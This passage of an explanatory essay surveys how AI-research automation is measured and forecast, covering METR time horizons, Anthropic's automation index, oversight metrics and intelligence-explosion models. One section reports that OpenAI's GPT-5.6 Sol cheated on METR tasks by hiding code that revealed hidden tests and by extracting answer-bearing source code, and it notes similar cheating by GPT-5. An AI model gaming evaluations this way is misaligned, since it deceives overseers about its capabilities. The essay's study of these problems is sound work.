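People still cited the 2024 result after models had improved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts for governments, describes a research-engineering benchmark on which agents beat people at two-hour tasks and do worse at eight-hour ones. The benchmark is almost certainly RE-Bench, which uses the same tasks with different time limits. A policymaker who read the report's description in February 2026 might have concluded that AI could not yet match an expert's full day of work. Google's 2025 results already suggested otherwise on some tasks, and by September 2026 the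 best systems were completing research tasks that take experts hours to days.

RE-Bench therefore probably no longer separates the leading agents from experts at eight hours. It also can't measure how far beyond that level the agents have gone, because METR has no human attempts longer than eight hours to compare them with. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list this kind of saturation as a general weakness of such tests. They also note that real research has unclear goals and messier feedback, that public tasks can leak into a model's training data, and that results depend on how the testers set up the agent. In their view, high scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

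### Later interviews

Testing AI on individual tasks can't show what would happen if it did all of them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about this with five current or former researchers at leading companies. The interviews took place in March 2024, before Owen's study came out. The researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, but its supply of chips would grow only at the recent rate.

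They guessed that AI progress would then be 2 to 20 times as fast, so a decade's progress would take six months to five years. Most of them attributed the difference between 900 and 20 to the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code is most of the work, but some methods work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, improves GPT-3 but may do nothing for GPT-2. All five researchers came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considered their views most representative of people who expect fast progress.

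For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason in its February 2026 policy.

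Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, discussed it regularly and said their leaders encouraged these discussions. Academics were more sceptical, and one participant said that anyone raising such ideas in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". This difference supports the view that the companies' policies reflected what their staff already believed. But the policies were up to two years old when the interviews took place, so they may also have shaped those beliefs.

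The sample limits what the numbers can show. The interviewers invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and people who write about an idea tend to take it seriously, even when they criticise it. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

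Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. If the first group is right, outsiders will need a company's permission to run tests like RE-Bench on those models. Participants also disagreed about whether governments or companies should set red lines, meaning limits that trigger a strong response. One forecaster argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the underlying danger. RE-Bench scores illustrate this trade-off, since they are exact but people disagree about what they imply. Anthropic's one-sentence threshold of February 2026 had the opposite problem, since it named the danger directly but was hard to measure.

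Anthropic's wording also seems to have spread to forecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a pilot study in which experts estimated that, if AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, there was an 18% chance that AI would soon compress the progress of 2018 to 2024 into two years. Anthropic had used the same years as the baseline for its 2024 threshold. Such a specific match is unlikely to be chance, although both could have taken the period from Epoch AI's data.

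### Fourteen ways to measure automation

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, wanted to know what was happening inside the companies, which benchmarks don't measure. They outlined AI research "roughly following Owen" and proposed 14 metrics. Five come from experiments, such as tests of agents and comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks. Two come from staff surveys. The other seven are records that a company could keep, including how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, how it divides its computing power, and which actions AI systems may take without approval.

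Many of the metrics concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and free people to review them. It could also widen it, if agents produce more work than anyone can read or if researchers lose touch with their own code. No single metric can show which is happening. For example, a company might hire more researchers during rapid automation because AI has made each one more valuable. The authors recommend reading the metrics together. They would worry if AI took a larger part in important decisions while the number of defects in its work also rose.

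Surveys are the easiest of these measurements to make, but it is also easy to get them wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR found inadequate, cited a survey of how staff used its model. METR (2026) thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and people's poor judgment of their own speed. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Five participants had asked Owen for productivity studies, but because self-reports are unreliable, such studies need controlled trials, which are slow and expensive.

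Anthropic has since published some figures close to those that Chan and colleagues asked for. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Junior technical positions also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded to this oversight gap by building tools to monitor the agents.

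### A list of research tasks

The other line of work from Owen's study led to a longer list of tasks, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), which sets out more than sixty in six categories. Joe Kwon, one of its three authors, had also worked on the 14 metrics, and the authors thank Owen for feedback. Economists use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks in each, to study automation. Its entry for computer scientists includes tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost anything an AI researcher does.

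Epoch AI's list is much finer. The category for running things, for example, separates watching training runs from keeping clusters of chips healthy and from keeping a public service stable. The authors split a task wherever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how much current AI automates each task:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
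| 1 | Helps now and then, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates, doing large pieces under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Works alone from start to finish, with little or no human involvement |

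The authors call their ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. They add that future systems might improve AI in ways that look nothing like today's research, in which case a list of human tasks would not capture the change. For example, an AI that shares its results directly with other copies could skip writing summaries for them without slowing down.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

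Three months later, Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale in what it calls a prototype R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", level 4 on the scale, at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

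Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. At level 4, a person still makes the request, corrects the course and approves the result. If AI had fully automated 26% of the tasks, research output would be 1.35 to 2.5 times as high under Davidson's formulas. That range includes the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold, but the threshold concerns the rate of progress, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

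The 26% figure is also Anthropic's own measurement of itself. The company worked from internal records, including Slack messages, and said in its post that it used its own models to make the ratings. A constant error would affect the trend less than the level, and a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to dismiss. But the records may have changed as agents began to write more of them. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic would like other developers to reproduce the index and third parties to validate the results.

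METR, an outside group, examined the pace of Anthropic's research that autumn using a different method. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

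As with the August risk report, Anthropic withheld material that it said could help competitors. This time, that material was most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

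## METR's time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, four months after RE-Bench. The measure put tasks ranging from a few seconds to more than a day on one scale, so METR could compare models released years apart.

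Anthropic had already described its test tasks by how long they take an expert. METR scored each model on that scale, which let forecasters fit a trend line to the scores and extend it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. The tasks given to AI agents include identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and writing graphics-chip code that makes a trading program much faster (8 hours).

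METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For example, if two people take one hour and four hours, the task's length is two hours rather than two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks.

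Each agent then tries every task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever β is.

Suppose an agent produces the invented results below. The best-fitting curve has *h* = 2 hours and β = 1.

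| Task length | Attempts that succeeded | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 68% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 49% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 20% |

The curve passes 50% at two hours and 80% at 30 minutes, so those are the agent's 50% and 80% horizons. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is always a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a flatter curve of β = 0.5, it would be a sixteenth, or seven and a half minutes for this agent. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

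If the next model's 50% horizon is four hours and its curve is equally steep, its success rate rises from 50% to 67% on two-hour tasks and from 20% to 33% on eight-hour tasks. A second doubling raises the rate on two-hour tasks to 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) makes the same point about the real data. If the horizon doubles every seven months, agents will go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in 14 months.

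An agent's 50% success rate at its horizon is also an average, and its rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every attempt at another third. Its results on the rest varied from one attempt to the next.

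### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which METR added in April 2025. If the trend continued, AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR was much more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together and barely change the doubling time.

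METR (2026) revised the measurements in January with 228 tasks, increasing the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Some of this acceleration came from the new tasks, because the figure since 2024 had been 109 days on the old ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) passed on a colleague's warning that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the measured speedup in 2025.

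In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistics. A penalty in the fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too flat, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The same analysis found that a few failures on easy tasks could raise a model's horizon, because they flatten the whole curve and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. When METR counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9. Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, cutting the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

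By then the new suite was already running out of difficult tasks, and METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, testers need a good number of tasks that it fails.

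METR's next update came on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier readings. The horizon grew from about two hours in April 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026, which is a little over four doublings in 17 months, or one about every four months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach a month of work in spring 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the 2025 paper.

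The update also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the results. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gap matters for AI research because the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought that choosing directions and interpreting results would be the hardest parts to automate.

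### How the trend became a deadline

A month after the first paper, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* used that paper's trend to argue that automated AI research was close enough to prepare for. Its proposals came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors were from institutions in China, North America and elsewhere. They projected that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a full working week, and that companies would then have strong reasons to use them for their own research. They also wrote that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so companies would have to start immediately, in April 2025.

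The authors noted that trends on short tasks may not hold for longer ones, and claimed only that automation within a few years was a real possibility. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours only in late 2027, so their date probably relied on the faster growth of 2024. If Faisal's figure for Astra is right, the projection was slightly too slow.

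The paper sets two thresholds, each with measures that a company should have in place by the time it gets there:

- **Agents automate most internal research and engineering.** A company has reached this point if giving up its AI agents would cost it more productivity than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then it should thoroughly understand how its models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
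- **Agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities.** They can do so within about a year, with less than 100 times the computation of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By then the company should quickly tell its government about any catastrophic risk that its AI-assisted research reveals, and should be able to stop well-funded attackers, its own staff and its own models from stealing its software.

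OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides survey evidence on the first of these. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, not far below the paper's half. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a willingness to trade colleagues for three months is weak evidence about a permanent loss. The paper also calls its thresholds communication tools, so a company that reaches one has not broken any commitment.

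METR used the trend similarly in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which introduces a pilot study by explaining that agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) cited the growth of the 50% horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025 as one reason for updating the International AI Safety Report early.

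Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's policies all covered AI research automation before METR published its time horizon measure, so the measure can't be the origin of the policy category. It made the issue seem more urgent, and its influence reached far beyond safety researchers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing for higher scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

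### Judging a model whose horizon METR could not fix

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a horizon, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed what the hidden tests would check. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gave three estimates:

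| How METR treats the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three ways of scoring attempts that involve cheating are unsatisfactory. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting these attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes rewards a skill that METR did not set out to measure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR's earlier *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) described the same problem in GPT-5, where an automated review of the model's reasoning had detected many cases of cheating.

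METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a sensible conclusion about one more model in a series, but relying on the trend has a serious weakness as a general method, because a threshold for runaway improvement is meant to catch a model that departs from the trend. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its private information, though METR reported that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

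METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic relied largely on an index of benchmark scores instead. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which could put it well below or well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An index avoids having to time people on very long tasks, but METR warned that this one still covers work that is easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

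### Benchmark tasks and real research

The most common objection to METR's tasks is that they are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program scores every task, that agents rarely have to cooperate or economise, and that their mistakes seldom have serious consequences. He also thinks the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care taken over the tasks but thinks that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty and that METR's publicity left out the paper's qualifications.

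METR had conceded much of this from the start. In the 2025 paper, it rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. It later found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The evidence therefore supports the growth rate of time horizons better than their absolute length, which is what a policy threshold depends on.

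OpenAI has tested its agents on internal research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, while the best models on METR's newest suite do so on tasks of about a week. The rate also varied by type of work and was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

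Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show benchmarks, and forecasts built on them such as the AI 2027 scenario, greatly overstate what AI can do. One of METR's own findings may explain much of the gap. When METR tried its method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. METR's task lengths measure how long people new to a project take, so a task that takes a contractor 40 hours could take somebody who knows the code about two to eight. OpenAI's result falls within that range. A company's threshold concerns its own experienced staff, so it should use the shorter figure.

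Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He finds that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But if the curve is as steep as the one in the worked example, the rise in OpenAI's success rates since March would mean that the 50% horizon roughly tripled in seven months, close to METR's pace. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to settle which is right.

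Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with the scale. They reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a doubling above half an hour probably represents more progress than one just below it.

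### Reliability

Testers need fewer tasks to measure a time horizon at a 50% success rate than at a higher one, but a 50% success rate is too low for important work. METR agrees that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot. It has not reported a 99% horizon because it would need about 300 very different tasks in every range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If a faulty scoring program made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

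METR adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate a research speed-up from a time horizon, METR would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, and checking and correcting the agent's work.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

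METR has tried to measure the speed-up directly. In July 2025 it published a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it.

At the time, the best public models had horizons of one to two hours, and the tasks took about two hours on average. The two results are compatible because the developers knew their code well, as did the maintainers in METR's other experiment. Instructing an agent and checking its work can easily take longer than doing a job one already understands, and an agent's code may pass automatic tests without being good enough for the project to accept.

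METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Returning developers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Such trials become harder to run as the tools become more useful, because they need people willing to work without AI.

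## Whether automated software research would speed itself up

METR's trial measured how much AI helps people who still do the work themselves. Many people who worry about automated AI research are thinking of a later stage, when AI does all the research and each improvement makes it a better researcher. The most specific version of this fear is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps speeding up its own development on the chips a company already has. This could happen quickly, because a company can start using a better model for research almost at once, while better chips take years to make and install.

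I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. Yudkowsky reduced the question to a number, *k*, that he had no way to calculate. Economists have replaced *k* with the returns to software research, *r*, which researchers can at least try to estimate from past data.

### The condition for a self-sustaining speed-up

Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. The usual formula, which the economist Charles Jones developed for research in general in 1995, is:

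growth rate of *S* = *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is smaller, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder research gets as software improves. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves half as fast for the same effort.

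While people do the research, the effort *R* grows only as fast as companies hire. If *R* grows steadily, progress settles at the pace where the extra effort offsets the extra difficulty. Efficiency *S* then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of *R*, and this ratio is *r*. If *R* has doubled every year and *S* has doubled 1.2 times a year, *r* is 1.2.

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *R* depends on *S*. Software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *R* with *S* in the formula gives:

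growth rate of *S* = *S*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and growth speeds up as software improves. If *r* is 1, growth stays at the same pace, and if *r* is below 1, growth slows down.

If β is 1 and *r* is 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling takes about 15% more time. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate for language models, eight months, as the length of the first doubling.

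| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (about 1,000×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months | 3.9 years |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 0.8 | 8 months | 13.9 months | 27.9 months | 13.5 years |

At *r* = 1.2, software efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after a little over five years. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

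Even if *r* is below 1, automation could greatly speed up progress for years, because it could itself increase research effort enormously. If *r* is 0.8 and automation multiplies research effort by ten on the first day, progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast (10^0.8) and then slows. It returns to its old pace only when software is 10,000 times as efficient, nearly four years later. At the old pace, software would have improved about 50-fold in that time. A company could therefore far exceed the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's threshold without a self-sustaining explosion.

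### Estimates of *r*

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI surveyed ways to estimate such formulas in 2024. One case they studied was Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers keep public records of the changes they test. They estimated its *r* at about 0.8, too low for chess software to have sustained its own progress. The data on Stockfish are unusually good, but it is a weak guide to AI because language models have improved by quite different methods. All three had also worked on Epoch AI's study of algorithmic progress, the source of the 2.8× a year in Anthropic's 2024 threshold.

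In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who had moved to the research group Forethought, took up the question for AI itself. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* concludes that software progress could plausibly bring faster and faster advances even if hardware stayed fixed. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated the size of such an explosion. They assumed that half of recent AI progress came from software, that computing power for experiments stays constant, and that AI labour grows in proportion to software. Their median *r* was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

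Davidson and Houlden thought there was about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Since they credited software with only half of past progress, three years of total progress would require as much software progress as normally happens in six years. Both rates are much faster than the one Anthropic uses, which is two years of progress in one year.

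The best-known estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. Their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, respectively. The first two extend below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with progress that fades. Ho and Whitfill argued that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

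One of their problems is measuring research effort. They counted the people who had published papers in a field, but progress in language models also depends on neighbouring fields and on employees who never publish. This distorts *r* only if those groups grew at a different rate from the published authors, and nobody knows whether they did.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates what Ho and Whitfill's averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, would imply. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one would take 24% less time than the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

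The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is suspicious because it implies that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times the progress, while Davidson's model and common experience suggest that crowding makes each researcher less productive. Halving both exponents leaves *r* unchanged at about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months. So a company could not work out how much time it had from *r* alone, even if it knew *r* exactly.

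The estimates of *r* also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They use the computation needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to run each one. More efficient training yields a more capable model, and it is unclear how many extra researchers that is worth. Developers' computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out post-training, which would make them too low.

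### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

The scenario AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, forecasts a fast takeoff without estimating *r*. Its milestones are a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task in AI research, then a superhuman AI researcher that can do the whole job, then systems that far exceed the best people. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up research by then. They used speedups of 5 times for the superhuman coder and 25 times for the superhuman researcher.

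If people alone needed five years to get from one milestone to the next, AI would need a year at the first factor and two and a half months at the second. The forecast goes from superhuman coders to superintelligence in about a year. Later steps would take people far longer, so the result depends on AI's help growing faster than the difficulty of the work. This is the same comparison as the one between λ and β, but the forecasters made it mostly by judgement.

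A month later, Josephson (2025) asked in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, whether such a takeoff could happen, and suggested that the answer may depend on whether a software intelligence explosion occurs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since returned to its original date. According to the title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

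### Whether computing power would stop it

The formula for *r* treats research as labour alone, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that only partly replace each other. If *C* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is the amount of thinking, both set to 1 today, the pace of progress is:

(½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) describes how well thinking and chips can replace each other in research. If ρ is negative, research needs both, and adding thinking without adding chips eventually stops helping. Davidson worked through this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

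Small changes in ρ change the ceiling a lot. The last column of the table shows the effect of 900 times as much thinking, the amount used in Forethought's 2024 interviews with five researchers from leading companies.

| ρ | Speed-up with unlimited thinking | Speed-up with 900× the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 4× | 3.7× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 10× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× | 17× |

The five researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and every row of the last column falls within that range. These guesses are all far below 900, which is consistent with the objection, but they can't show whether the ceiling is two or a thousand times today's pace. An Epoch AI blog post that Davidson quotes similarly argued that a software-driven acceleration would last only until computing power ran short, and that nobody had a good estimate of how soon that would be.

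Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to supply one in August 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured total computing power, labour and chips appeared to be good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments each company could run at the size of the largest models of the time, the two appeared to be complements, like the inputs in the table. The results conflict because the largest models grew along with the companies' chip supplies. A company with ten times the chips can't run more full-size experiments if full size is also ten times larger.

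Which of these measures is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and some methods work only at large scale. Another 2025 study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that algorithms for pretraining had improved about 2.5× a year at the largest scale and 1.5× at small scale. If better algorithms need ever more chips to show their benefit, software progress on fixed hardware would eventually run out. But researchers may have developed such algorithms because companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had reason to look for other kinds of improvements.

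There are several replies to the objection:

- Davidson accepted an argument from history against the simple formula. The ratio of chips to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude over the years, and neither has become a hard limit, as it should have if ρ were strongly negative. He found this argument less powerful when the scarce input is full-size experiments.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper as well as training, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps only if companies don't use the saving to make every experiment larger.
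- More thinking could make each experiment worth more. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed suggested that AI could stop failing runs early, avoid subtle bugs and choose experiments better. It could also work on fine-tuning and prompting, which use few chips. They disagreed on whether the gains from better experimental design would be small or very large.

Time, like chips, limits how fast automated research can go. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and some problems have to be solved one after another. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite on a definite date unless the time between generations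 quickly approaches zero. If every generation takes three months, progress may accelerate enormously, but it stays finite.

Ord's point is about the mathematical limit and offers little reassurance in practice. Any safety process that takes a year would still fall behind a company that made a generation's worth of progress in each training run, with each gain larger than the last. Companies can also improve a finished model through further post-training without waiting for a new one.

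### Epoch AI's doubters

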